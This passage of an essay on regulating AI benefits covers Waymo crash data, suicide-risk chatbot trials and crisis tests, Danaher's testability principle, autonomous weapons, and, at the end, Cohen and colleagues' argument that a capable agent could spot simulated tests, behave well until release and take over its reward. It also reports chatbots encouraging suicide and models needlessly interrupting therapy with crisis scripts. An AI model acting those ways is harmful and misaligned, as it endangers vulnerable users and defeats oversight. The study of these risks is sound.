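Passing depends on only three crashes, though. If we treat the benchmark as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 7 to 94. Three more serious-injury crashes would bring the ratio below 10, and some may be missing from the count, because Waymo confirms severity from police reports and marks a case "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication. The estimate has also changed with more miles. In March, after 170 million miles, Waymo (2026) reported a 92% reduction, a ratio of 12.5. Chance can't explain the gap between 3 and 58, but a regulator shouldn't treat 95% as a precise figure.

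The airbag result may be true even though it fails the rule. With 80 crashes, chance is a minor concern. The E-value is about 10, so a hidden difference could explain the whole reduction only if its effect were far stronger than that of hour or weather is likely to be after researchers have matched the areas. Whether a company passes also depends on the choice of outcome. If Waymo counted only airbags that deployed in its own vehicles, the reduction would be 95% and the ratio 22, but that count would leave out airbags in the other cars. A regulator should therefore choose the outcome before seeing which one passes.

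### An independent check

Critics have asked for more evaluations from outside the company, and IIHS produced one in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) removed minor crashes from the driverless cars' records instead of estimating how many human crashes went unreported.

The three researchers started with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. Removing those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash left 736 with usable descriptions. The researchers read these and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They kept 159, of which 64 involved Waymo taxis with no human driver. They compared these with human drivers' police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, leaving out freeways.

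| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The overall ratio of Waymo's crash rate to the comparison rate was 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). For injury crashes, the ratio was 0.19, almost the same as Waymo's own result. Austin can be ignored because the taxis had driven only about half a million miles there.

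The obvious weakness is that the researchers decided which crashes to discard. But human drivers would have had about 203 crashes over the same distance, so the difference would disappear only if the researchers were wrong about nearly half of the 308 driverless Waymo crashes they discarded.

The San Francisco result is less certain, because the advantage disappears if 14 crashes there were wrongly discarded. The most likely reason for the weak result is the benchmark, which covers Oakland and other surrounding areas, while the taxis mostly kept to the dense city. The official estimate of human mileage in the area also jumped in 2024, possibly because of a data error. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, about five times the institute's 1.27. Waymo's current rate of 0.67 is still 47% below the institute's figure, and that comparison is unfavorable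 to Waymo because its rate includes minor injuries that people wouldn't report. A regulator can be confident that injuries fell in San Francisco, but not about whether they fell by half or by nine-tenths.

The comparison with human drivers may favour Waymo because its taxis seem to spend more time on slow streets. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes.

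The study contains a rough test for hidden differences. Waymo's taxis hit other vehicles from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, but other drivers hit the taxis from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars. Smoother braking might explain some of that 40%, and chance could explain all of it. At worst, all of it comes from easier roads or a faulty benchmark. The taxis' overall crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate, and dividing that by 0.60 to remove a bias of that size leaves a 47% reduction in crashes.

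The study isn't completely independent, because it uses Waymo's mileage and Teoh and Kidd helped write the methods checklist that Waymo's researchers follow. Still, two teams made different assumptions and got similar results for injuries, which is more reassuring than if the second team had reused the first one's method.

### What the critics say

Some critics say the average human driver is too low a standard, because the average includes drunk and distracted people. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* calls "safer than humans" an unpleasant standard. Teoh and colleagues say that a lower crash rate doesn't by itself make a system safe. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are. That is a fair answer if its taxis replace ordinary driving, but if its passengers would otherwise take an Uber or a train, the right comparison is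 with a professional driver or a much safer form of transport. Waymo says no public data exist for comparing it with other taxis. An insurance study that Waymo worked on used a tougher comparison, with cars from 2018 to 2021, and found that Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims.

Another complaint is that a taxi with nobody inside has fewer people to injure. Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved empty vehicles, and those were less likely to cause an injury. Including empty vehicles exaggerates how well the cars drive, although having fewer people in danger is also a benefit. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and airbag crashes fell by 82% too. This is a good reply, because if empty seats had lowered the injury figure, airbag crashes should have fallen by less than injury crashes.

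Empty taxis also add traffic. Streetsblog cites a report that Waymos spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars. Waymo says total mileage would have to rise by more than 80% before crashes increased, but this is the wrong calculation. At 18% of the human injury-crash rate, a taxi must replace more than 18 miles of human driving for every 100 miles it drives to reduce crashes. Most taxi trips probably meet that condition easily, but a trip that replaces a train journey doesn't, even if total traffic barely rises.

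Crash counts also miss dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet hurt anyone. The National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation after Austin's school district reported that several Waymos had passed stopped school buses. A child crossing the road could have been killed, but these incidents don't appear in crash data. A regulator needs a separate way to collect reports of them.

Critics also blame the cars for crashes that other people cause. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes with an injury or airbag deployment and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Waymo supplied the crash descriptions, but they don't affect the comparison with human drivers, which counts crashes regardless of fault.

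### The argument for releasing cars early

Waymo's record exists only because regulators let its taxis onto the roads before anyone could prove they were safer. In a second RAND study, *The Enemy of Good*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves argued that waiting would have led to more deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes their model.

Kalra and Groves modelled how many American lives driverless cars could save by 2070. In one scenario, the cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average driver, and are about 90% safer by 2035. They save 1.1 million lives. In another, regulators wait until 2040, when the cars are nearly perfect, and the cars save 580,000. Early release saves more because the cars are on the road for 20 more years and because, in the model, they improve faster the more they are driven. It saved more lives in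 the long term in all 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves tried, and in most of them it saved more in the near term too.

The model assumes that the cars are 10% safer at release. Proving a 10% lower death rate would take about 51 billion miles of driving, by the formula in Kalra's own 2016 paper. A regulator who adopted the rule would have no way to tell whether a car met it, and a car 10% more dangerous than human drivers would look almost the same in early data. Kalra accepted this, saying in Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*, "No one yet knows how we will demonstrate that level of safety."

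Kalra also worried that one bad crash could cause a backlash and put the technology "on ice for 20 years". She thought the best time to release the cars was probably when they were somewhere between barely better than human drivers and nearly perfect. Her concern about a backlash was reasonable, since Uber's programme shut down after a test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise's did after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of a company developing driverless vehicles, and said he had no influence on the report.

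Waymo's measured benefit is far larger than 10%, so its results don't vindicate the 10% rule, but they do suggest a more practical one. Over 10 million miles, human drivers would have about 16 airbag crashes and a fleet like Waymo's about 3, a difference that would almost never arise by chance. A regulator could let a small fleet drive that far and let it expand only if it showed a difference of roughly that size. This would expose far fewer people to risk than general release, but it wouldn't reveal much about deaths.

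### Why Waymo's record doesn't cover other companies

Other companies' cars have different sensors, software and operating rules, and nobody can calculate their crash rates from public data. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles.

Crash counts alone can be misleading. Between June 2025 and July 2026, Waymo vehicles were in 1,200 of the 1,434 automated-driving crashes in the federal file, according to Reyes. That could mean Waymo is dangerous or that it does most of the driving. In the IIHS study, 35% of Cruise's crashes were serious enough to report to police, compared with 18% of Waymo's. This is a good reason not to assume the two were equally safe, though it doesn't show that Cruise crashed more often per mile. In an April 2026 letter, IIHS (2026) asked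 the federal regulator to make every company report its mileage each month for each location.

Waymo's results may not apply to its own future service either. None of the cities in its data gets much snow, so neither Waymo nor any other company can rely on its record in Phoenix to judge whether taxis would be safe in a Minneapolis winter. The comparisons also exclude freeways. They combine many versions of Waymo's software, so an average over 271 million miles could hide a recent decline in safety.

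## Chatbots for people at risk of suicide: a benefit claimed on thin evidence

Regulators can judge Waymo's taxis from records of crashes and miles driven, but they have no comparable data on suicidal people who confide in chatbots. About 1.2 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal intent in conversations with ChatGPT. Nobody publishes how many of them go on to attempt suicide, or how many similar people who don't use chatbots do.

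Supporters say that chatbots offer help at any hour to people who would otherwise get none. Nearly half of American adults with a mental illness received no treatment in 2024, according to a figure cited by Varadarajan and colleagues. In low-income countries, fewer than one in ten people with depression or anxiety get any care, according to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026). But the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues showed that many chatbot users already have care.

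A chatbot could make a crisis worse or take the place of someone who could have helped. The US broadcaster NPR reported that Sophie Rottenberg, before her death, confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) cites a 14-year-old Florida boy whom a chatbot on the companion app Character.AI encouraged to kill himself, and a lawsuit alleging that Google's Gemini drove a man to suicide.

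Individual deaths can reveal dangerous behaviour by a chatbot, but a regulator can't use them to determine whether it raises or lowers the number of suicides. If 100 million Americans used a chatbot that had no effect on suicide, about 14,000 of them would still die by suicide each year at the national rate of 14 per 100,000. Many would probably have mentioned their distress to it. Stories of people whom a chatbot saved have the same limitation.

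### The thirty Replika users

The best-known figure in favour of these chatbots comes from a survey of students who used Replika. Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, emailed people on a list of the app's users in late 2021 and paid each participant $20. Of the 1,006 students who took part, 30 volunteered that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. The abstract describes this as 3% reporting that the app "halted their suicidal ideation", which is a different outcome, because a person can hold back from an attempt and still have suicidal thoughts.

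The 3% also can't be used to calculate a success rate. The students raised the subject themselves, so nobody knows how many of the 1,006 had been suicidal. The share of suicidal students who credited Replika would be half if 60 had been suicidal, but only a tenth if 300 had been.

The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the 30 would have got through the crisis without the app. It included only students who had used Replika for more than a month, which left out anyone who gave up sooner, and anyone who had died could not respond. One student reported feeling dependent on the app, two disliked its sexual conversations, and about 8% said it had displaced some of their contact with people. But the survey could not count any suicide attempts the app may have provoked.

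These gaps could make a harmful app look beneficial. Suppose 2,000 students install an app, and 60 of them would attempt suicide within a year without it. The app prevents 30 of those attempts but provokes 40 other students to attempt suicide, so the total rises to 70. Half the students stop using it within a month, including all 40 it harmed but none of the 30 it saved. In a survey of the remaining 1,000, 30 would say the app saved them and nobody would report any harm.

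Maples and colleagues acknowledged selection bias and wrote that their positive findings needed further study before anyone drew conclusions about efficacy. The findings may also not hold for other versions of Replika. The 2021 version combined a language model with scripts by clinical psychologists, and it referred users to crisis lines as soon as they typed certain keywords. The reports of thirty people who credit the app with saving their lives justify a trial, but they are not strong enough evidence to tell suicidal people that it works.

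### What the trials have tested

There is much stronger evidence for Therabot, though not about suicide. Dartmouth researchers trained this therapy chatbot on conversations written by experts. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, describes its 2025 trial in 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Of these, 106 were randomly assigned to Therabot, with daily prompts for four weeks and optional use for four more. The other 104 went on a waiting list.

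In the Therabot group, depression symptoms fell by an average of 51%, anxiety symptoms by 31%, and concerns about weight and body image by 19%, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). All three improvements were significantly larger than in the waiting-list group. But the percentages measure change since the start of the trial, and people often seek help when they feel worst, then improve somewhat even without treatment. If depression symptoms in the waiting-list group had fallen by 20%, Therabot would account for only about 31 of the 51 percentage points. Comparison with a waiting list also can't separate the effect of the chatbot's therapy from the effect of receiving attention, and Heinz and colleagues want the next trial to use an active comparator.

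Staff were ready to step in throughout the trial. They intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected the chatbot 13 times after inappropriate replies such as medical advice. The trial therefore tested Therabot together with its staff, so a company that released the software alone would be releasing an untested product. At the trial's rate of safety interventions, a million users would need about 140,000. Heinz himself said that no generative AI was ready to work in mental health without supervision.

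The trial also excluded anyone in treatment for active suicidality, according to its registry entry, Veeva's *Chatbot for depression, anxiety and eating disorders*. Veeva's *Use of a generative AI (Gen AI) chatbot for anxiety and depression* lists a smaller Therabot study of people with cannabis problems, which excludes those at moderate or high risk of suicide. Some trial participants expressed suicidal thoughts to Therabot, but the trial was far too small to measure the chatbot's effect on suicide attempts.

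Other trials of chatbots support the same conclusion. *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots* (Sohn, Ha and colleagues) collected 39 randomised trials published up to October 2025. SmarterArticles reports that it found an improvement in depression of 0.31 standard deviations, which would mean the average chatbot user was doing better than about 62% of the comparison group. That is a small but useful effect if it is real, though 35 of the 39 trials had a high risk of bias. The effect also may not last. *AI Safety Training can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of 18 trials that found no substantial effect three months later.

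These analyses pooled measures of depression and anxiety, and better scores on those measures don't guarantee fewer suicide attempts. In the app trial by Bryan and colleagues, the results were encouraging for suicidal thoughts but not for attempts.

### What the 16 per cent figure counted

At the start of their April 2026 preprint, Suhas and colleagues also repeat a popular statistic, that only 16% of chatbot interventions using large language models have been rigorously tested for clinical efficacy. The number comes from a 2025 review in *World Psychiatry* by Hua, Siddals, Ma and others, which classified 160 studies of mental health chatbots from 2020 to 2024. Among the studies of language models, 16% tested whether symptoms improved, and 77% were still at an early stage of validation.

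The figure counts studies rather than chatbots, so a chatbot with five studies is counted five times and a commercial product that nobody has studied is left out. Suhas and colleagues describe the figure correctly later in the same preprint. They also cite a different review in which 16% of studies screened for harmful replies, and it is easy to confuse the two figures.

SmarterArticles argues that the share of products with such testing is almost certainly lower than 16%. That seems right, since many people use general-purpose chatbots that have never been tested in a clinical trial. But the percentage is a poor measure of progress. If 8 of 50 studies test efficacy, the share is 16%. If researchers then publish 50 more early studies, it falls to 8%, even though no evidence has been lost. The review also ended before Therabot's results came out. A regulator judging a particular chatbot can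 ignore the percentage, ask for every trial of that chatbot, and check whether any of them enrolled suicidal people.

### How chatbots respond in a crisis

Most of the recent evidence about chatbots and suicide comes from simulated conversations. For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 of them with 17 chatbots in September 2026. A scripted user disclosed suicidal thoughts, refused up to ten recommendations to seek outside help, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

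Every chatbot recommended outside help, nearly always in its first reply. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending it after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually kept recommending it through all ten refusals. In all five chatbots tested in two successive versions, the newer version stopped sooner. Only 2% of the replies that urged outside help included a question about what was keeping the person from seeking it.

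Repeating the recommendation is different from checking on the user's safety, however. The four Claude models rarely repeated it but asked about safety in nearly every reply to a refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about safety in fewer than 1% of its replies once the user had changed the subject.

These tests used the underlying models without the extra instructions that consumer apps may add. Liao and colleagues, most of whom work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, tested the public apps instead. They ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each, in which a language model played a person who was thinking about or planning suicide. Another language model checked every reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as validating hopeless beliefs or discouraging contact with other people.

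| Chatbot | Conversations with at least five harmful behaviours |
|---|---|
| Character.AI and Replika | 58–95% |
| Grok 4.3 | 65–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28–43% |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | 10–23% |

Replika's place near the top of this table makes the 30 students' testimony a weak basis for trusting the version people use now. It doesn't show that the students were wrong, because they used a version from 2021.

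The two tests also measure different things. Claude models did well in Singapore's test but ranked near the bottom for persistence in the other, so a company could advertise whichever result it preferred. Even the finding that every chatbot makes a referral may depend on the test. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help.

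### Why a good response is a surrogate outcome

A referral prevents a suicide attempt only if the user acts on it and the help works. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of every 1,000 people who get a referral call a crisis line, and that these calls prevent five attempts. Raising a chatbot's referral rate from 90% to 100% would then prevent 0.5 more attempts per 1,000 suicidal users. Persuading 200 of every 1,000 people referred to call, instead of 100, might prevent five more, even if the referral rate stayed the same.

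There is good reason to doubt that referrals alone achieve much. Nepal and colleagues cite evidence that only a minority of people call a crisis line after seeing its details when they search online about suicide. Programmes that encourage people to seek help have improved their attitudes towards seeking it but have not, on average, changed their behaviour. Varadarajan and colleagues found that people with more severe problems were less keen on chatbots with crisis escalation. Repeating the same phone number ten times might eventually persuade such a person to call, or it might teach them to hide their thoughts.

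A cautious reply can even interfere with treatment. In prolonged exposure, a therapy for trauma, a patient deliberately revisits a frightening memory under a therapist's guidance. Suhas and colleagues gave four models 250 scenarios from this therapy and found that the models interrupted it with calming exercises, false reassurance and crisis resources. In the most severe scenarios, three of the four scored between 0.22 and 0.33 out of 1 for therapeutic appropriateness, although all four scored above 0.9 for acknowledging the patient's feelings. Language models did the scoring, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. But a test that gives credit for every mention of a crisis line would have counted some of these mistakes as good responses.

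Varadarajan and colleagues write that no evaluation of a general-purpose chatbot has been shown to predict what happens to real users at high risk. To show that one does, researchers would need several comparisons of chatbot versions that measured both test scores and users' suicide attempts. If versions with better scores consistently led to fewer attempts, regulators could begin to rely on the scores.

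Until then, crisis tests are useful mainly for rejecting chatbots. A regulator can reject a chatbot that encourages a simulated user to carry out a suicide plan without waiting to see whether real people die. Passing the test shows only that the chatbot avoided some known mistakes with simulated users.

### Would a trial with suicidal participants be unethical?

Researchers already run such trials, including the app trials by Bryan and colleagues and by Torok and colleagues. Nobody in the Bryan trial went without care, because the control group also got usual treatment and help with safety planning, in which people write down their warning signs, ways of coping and whom to contact.

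A general-purpose chatbot poses a risk that a fixed course of modules doesn't. As Heinz put it, patients can say anything to it and it can say anything back. Giving one to suicidal people who have never used one would expose them to a new danger, and under London's rule at least a reasonable minority of experts would have to recommend it for them. That minority may be hard to find, since the American Psychological Association (2025) warned in a November advisory that products such as ChatGPT and Character.AI had little or no evidence base.

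The objection is much weaker for people who already confide in a chatbot. They face its risks whether or not anyone studies them, and a trial could compare two ways of protecting them. Researchers would still be responsible if they assigned someone a safeguard that experts considered inferior, but experts don't know which safeguard is better. Nepal and colleagues describe the right response to a refused referral as an open question that needs experimental evidence, which is close to clinical equipoise.

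### A trial of two safeguards

An acceptable trial might compare two versions of the same chatbot. Both would give crisis contacts as soon as a user mentioned suicide. If the user refused to use them, both would ask about immediate safety, continue the conversation, and repeat the referral if the danger seemed to grow. One version would also ask what made it hard to seek help and offer to connect the user to a human counsellor immediately.

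The trial would enrol adults who already used the chatbot and had had suicidal thoughts in the past month. Researchers would ask for consent when people were calm enough to give it. If anyone was in immediate danger, researchers would get them emergency care before discussing the research. A clinician would help each participant write a safety plan. The trial would also need the protections described earlier: weekly questions with follow-up calls, a frozen or fully logged model, and an independent monitoring committee.

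The main outcome would be suicide attempts over 12 months, which researchers would count from hospital records, death records and participants' own reports. If 5% of people given version A attempted suicide and version B cut that to 4%, the trial would need about 6,700 people per group. No single hospital could recruit that many, but both groups together would equal about 1% of the people who show signs of suicidal intent in conversations with ChatGPT in a week.

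The clinical work would be expensive. At the rate Jaroszewski and colleagues saw, a trial of this size would produce about 2,000 alerts in the first three months, and probably more because these participants would be at higher risk. It would therefore be sensible to start with a smaller trial of about 1,400 people, which would be enough to find out whether version B raised the share who contacted a human service within a month from 10% to 15%. If version B made no difference to that share, it would be unlikely to prevent many attempts, and the company could try something else before paying for the larger trial.

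This care might also prevent suicide attempts in both groups and hide some of the difference between the versions. Withholding it for that reason would be wrong. Researchers would have to report that they had tested the safeguards under supervision, and later compare the versions in routine use.

A trial that compares two versions of a chatbot, as this one does, can't show that either is better than no chatbot. Adding a third version that only directed users to human help would come closer to testing that. If the people given that version made fewer suicide attempts than the others, the case for letting chatbots counsel suicidal users would be much weaker.

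### What regulators have done

On 6 November 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee to consider a hypothetical therapy chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression. According to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), members thought that comparing the chatbot with a waiting list might not be ideal and that trial participants should resemble real patients. They wanted independent investigators to run high-quality trials over a substantial period, and they worried more about moderate to severe depression than about mild symptoms. For children and adolescents, they wanted large trials run by specialists. Evidence on adolescents matters because 72% of those in the US have used AI companions, according to a figure that Liao and colleagues cite.

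The advice was good, but it covered only products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools. A company that sells its chatbot as a companion or wellness app can therefore face much lighter regulation than one that says its chatbot treats depression, even if suicidal people use both.

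Speakers at the meeting disagreed about whether that is reasonable. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a support chatbot called Ash, argued that well-designed wellness products carry little risk and don't need prescriptive new rules. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research replied that vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Zuckerman has the better argument, because a label can't control what people tell a chatbot, and OpenAI's own figures for ChatGPT show that suicidal people use products sold for other purposes.

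The FDA (2026) followed up on 18 August with a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. Its framework considers how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). A chatbot that counsels suicidal people on its own would rank high on both. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency received hundreds of comments, but the paper isn't binding. By late September, the FDA's list of authorised AI devices included 1,614 products, none of them a generative AI product for a mental health condition, according to Moen's *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (2026), a page from the maker of a mental health app.

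Some states have moved faster. Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. This is a sensible minimum, and it covers products whose makers claim no medical purpose. But a referral is only a surrogate outcome, and all 17 chatbots in the audit by Nepal and colleagues already made one. The researchers also note that current laws don't say what a chatbot should do when the user refuses. Versions A and B would both refer users to crisis services, so a company could run the trial without withholding anything the law requires.

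## Benefits that no acceptable study could show in advance

For a few systems, every study design described so far fails. Researchers cannot randomise people, find a fair comparison in existing records, or learn enough from a small release. A regulator then needs a rule for deciding without such evidence, and the legal scholar John Danaher worked one out for an extreme case.

### Danaher's testability principle

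In 2014 the roboticist Ronald Arkin suggested that robots resembling children could treat people who are sexually attracted to children, as methadone treats heroin addiction. If he is right, the robots would prevent the abuse of real children. *Regulating Child Sex Robots* (Danaher, 2019) asks whether governments should let researchers test his suggestion.

1. **Restriction is the default.** Using such a robot reflects badly on the user's character, and nobody knows whether it would make abuse more or less likely. Danaher thinks these points together justify restricting the robots, though not necessarily by sending anyone to prison.
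2. **A proven benefit would override the default.** If the robots protected children, he would let licensed facilities and selected therapists use them.
3. **Without proof, the decision is about whether to allow a study.** A study costs time and money that could go elsewhere. It therefore needs a plausible mechanism and a reasonable prospect of showing whether the treatment worked.
4. **This study would probably have neither.** So the restriction stays.

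Danaher gives two reasons to doubt the mechanism. Current treatment uses therapy and medication to help people manage or suppress their desires, without giving them another outlet. And in most experiments on anger, people who vented it became more aggressive. The philosophers Moen and Sterri read surveys and crime statistics as evidence that substitutes reduce abuse, but Danaher replies that this evidence is indirect and that other studies contradict it.

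He gives more weight to his doubt that a study could settle the question. Researchers often run small studies and leave disappointing results unpublished. After more than forty years, they still disagree about whether pornography affects sexual offending. Most of the people this study would need are also hard to identify, because many seek treatment only after an arrest and many victims never report abuse.

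Undetected offending can greatly increase the number of participants a study needs. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the comparison group would commit an offence during the study and that the treatment would halve that rate. With perfect records, the sample-size formula used earlier gives about 900 people per group. If only one offender in five is detected, the recorded rates are 1% and 0.5%, and the study needs about 4,700 people per group, all willing to identify themselves to researchers. Even that many wouldn't be enough if the treatment changed offenders' chances of being caught.

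Danaher's complaint about scientific institutions looks weaker, because it applies to almost any study. He answers that other studies have a more plausible mechanism or pose less risk. The mechanism matters a great deal, because a treatment without a plausible one is less likely to work. Suppose 10 of 100 unlikely treatments work. If flawed studies detect half of the real benefits and wrongly report a benefit for 20% of the useless treatments, they will produce 5 correct successes and 18 false ones. A regulator who relaxed a restriction after each reported success would usually be mistaken.

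Danaher says his case is "not overwhelming or decisive", and he accepts that a reasonable person could still want the study. If such research went ahead, he would require researchers to register every study in advance, publish every result, avoid funding from companies with a stake in the answer, and plan how to stop the experiment and contain the devices.

### Does the principle favour the status quo?

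Nobody has run a trial of the restriction either. If Arkin is right, the restriction leaves some children exposed to abuse that treatment would have prevented, and that harm is just as hard to detect because offending is hidden. Requiring evidence only from people who want change favors whatever policy is already in place.

Danaher can reply that he doesn't object to new technology merely because it is untested. He usually favours experimenting when a technology's effects are uncertain, and he makes an exception here because he has a separate moral objection. But in *How Should we Regulate Child Sex Robots* (2020), a summary on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, he calls the initial argument for restriction "quite a weak one". If it is weak, the case for restriction depends mostly on the impossibility of testing, which counts against claims for the restriction as much as against claims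 for the robots.

The principle is easier to defend for a system that can injure people. That danger is a reason to restrict the system that doesn't depend on anyone's moral views, and incident records or laboratory tests may already show it. Also, if developers could get permission by making untestable claims, they would have an incentive to keep their claims vague and their logs secret, and to release a system to everyone before researchers could form a comparison group.

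A regulator should still ask what would happen if it refused. In Danaher's case, existing treatment would remain available, and one large German programme reports good results relative to a non-randomised comparison group. In computer security, attackers are acquiring better tools, so defenders' risk would not stay at today's level if they were refused a new system. The regulator has to compare deployment with the future without the system, and the principle gives much less support to refusal when that future looks dangerous.

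### Weapons that are said to spare civilians

Arkin has also argued that autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack, could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers. A robot doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself, and it doesn't act out of fear or revenge. At United Nations talks in 2018, the US government argued that autonomy could help armed forces notice civilians and strike more precisely.

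Much of Arkin's evidence concerns human failings, such as a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about one in ten reported mistreating civilians. That is a good reason to compare robots with something better than an average soldier, but it doesn't show that a robot would do better. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, writes that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested. It quotes a Pentagon unit's promise that experimental drones will "put fewer people in the line of fire". That could easily mean fewer soldiers, which would be a different benefit from protecting civilians.

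Battlefield records can't provide the missing comparison, because commanders decide which weapon to use. If they send autonomous drones mainly to empty front lines and people to crowded towns, the drones will kill fewer civilians per attack even if they are worse at recognising civilians. The recorded outcomes are also unreliable. If a weapon misclassifies a farmer as a fighter and the army relies on the weapon's log, the army will count the farmer as a dead fighter.

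Outsiders often can't even count the attacks. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a reported test in Ukraine in which drones had full authority to select and kill people. The report comes from a Ukrainian drone developer, and the government hasn't confirmed it. According to an unreleased Pentagon report described by The Intercept (2026), the department's centre for protecting civilians cut most of its staff and scrapped a records database.

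Even perfect records of every attack could miss the most important effect of autonomous weapons, which is their effect on how often an army attacks. In an invented example, an army makes 1,000 attacks that kill an average of 0.5 civilians each, or 500 in total. Autonomous weapons halve the average to 0.25, but they are so fast and cheap that the army makes 3,000 attacks and kills 750 civilians, 250 more than before. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) notes that existing research suggests unmanned weapons might affect leaders' readiness to use lethal force, though the effect remains unclear.

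Vision of Humanity reports more than 1,700 recorded civilian deaths in the 2026 Iran war, in which US forces used AI to speed up targeting and set a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. The death toll can't show whether AI increased or reduced civilian deaths, because nobody knows how many civilians would have died in a campaign planned without AI.

An army could run a silent trial, in which the software would process the same video that human operators watch and record whom it would have attacked. Independent investigators would then find out who was there. This would measure mistakes in recognising people, but it wouldn't show how enemies would adapt or whether the army would attack more often. Narrower claims are easier to test. For example, an army can fire dummy missiles at a missile defence system and count how many get through.

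So the broad claim has a plausible mechanism but does not meet Danaher's other condition, because nobody could tell whether the weapons had spared civilians overall. There may also be no outside regulator to require evidence. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), the Pentagon rejected limits that the AI company Anthropic had set in its defence contract, including a ban on using its products for fully autonomous weapons.

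### Agents that nobody can safely test

Testing some AI agents might itself cause the disaster. Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell made this argument in *Science* in 2024 about long-term planning agents, which are algorithms that make plans and prefer whichever one they expect to serve a goal better over a long period. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from Cohen's research centre at Berkeley, explains that to find out whether a very capable agent would escape human control, testers have to give it an opportunity to escape. A test without that opportunity is safe but may not show whether the agent would escape.

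Testers could try to fool the agent by running it in a simulation that it mistakes for the real world. Cohen told Kraus in a podcast interview that this would work until an agent recognised the simulation. That agent would have a reason to behave well until its release. Even years of successful tests on weaker agents would give researchers no information about the first agent able to recognise the test.

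Cohen expects trouble because reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that earn a high reward. He argues that a sufficiently capable agent would consider taking control of the process that delivers the reward, and would then try to stop people from interrupting it. His conclusion assumes, among other things, that the agent explores such possibilities and that a takeover is feasible. Cohen admits that many people would refuse a machine that fed them pleasant experiences, and that nobody understands the brain well enough to explain why people differ from the agent he describes. If training gave agents a similar reluctance, his conclusion might not follow.

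He and his colleagues propose that governments forbid developers to build long-term planning agents above a certain level of capability, and strictly control the resources needed to build them. Governments would relax the ban once scientists knew how to make such agents safe. This resembles Danaher's rule, but its default ban rests on the danger of losing control of the agents, a much stronger basis than disapproval of the users.

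The ban would still allow other kinds of AI. Cohen is much more comfortable with systems that imitate people, and he has designed an agent that works in a sealed room and optimizes only for rewards it receives before the door opens. A company that claims great benefits for an unrestricted agent should therefore compare it with these alternatives as well as with having no AI.

Enforcement would be difficult. Regulators would need a measurable proxy for capability, such as the amount of computing used in training. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) objects that training compute can be misleading for agents that do much of their reasoning after training.

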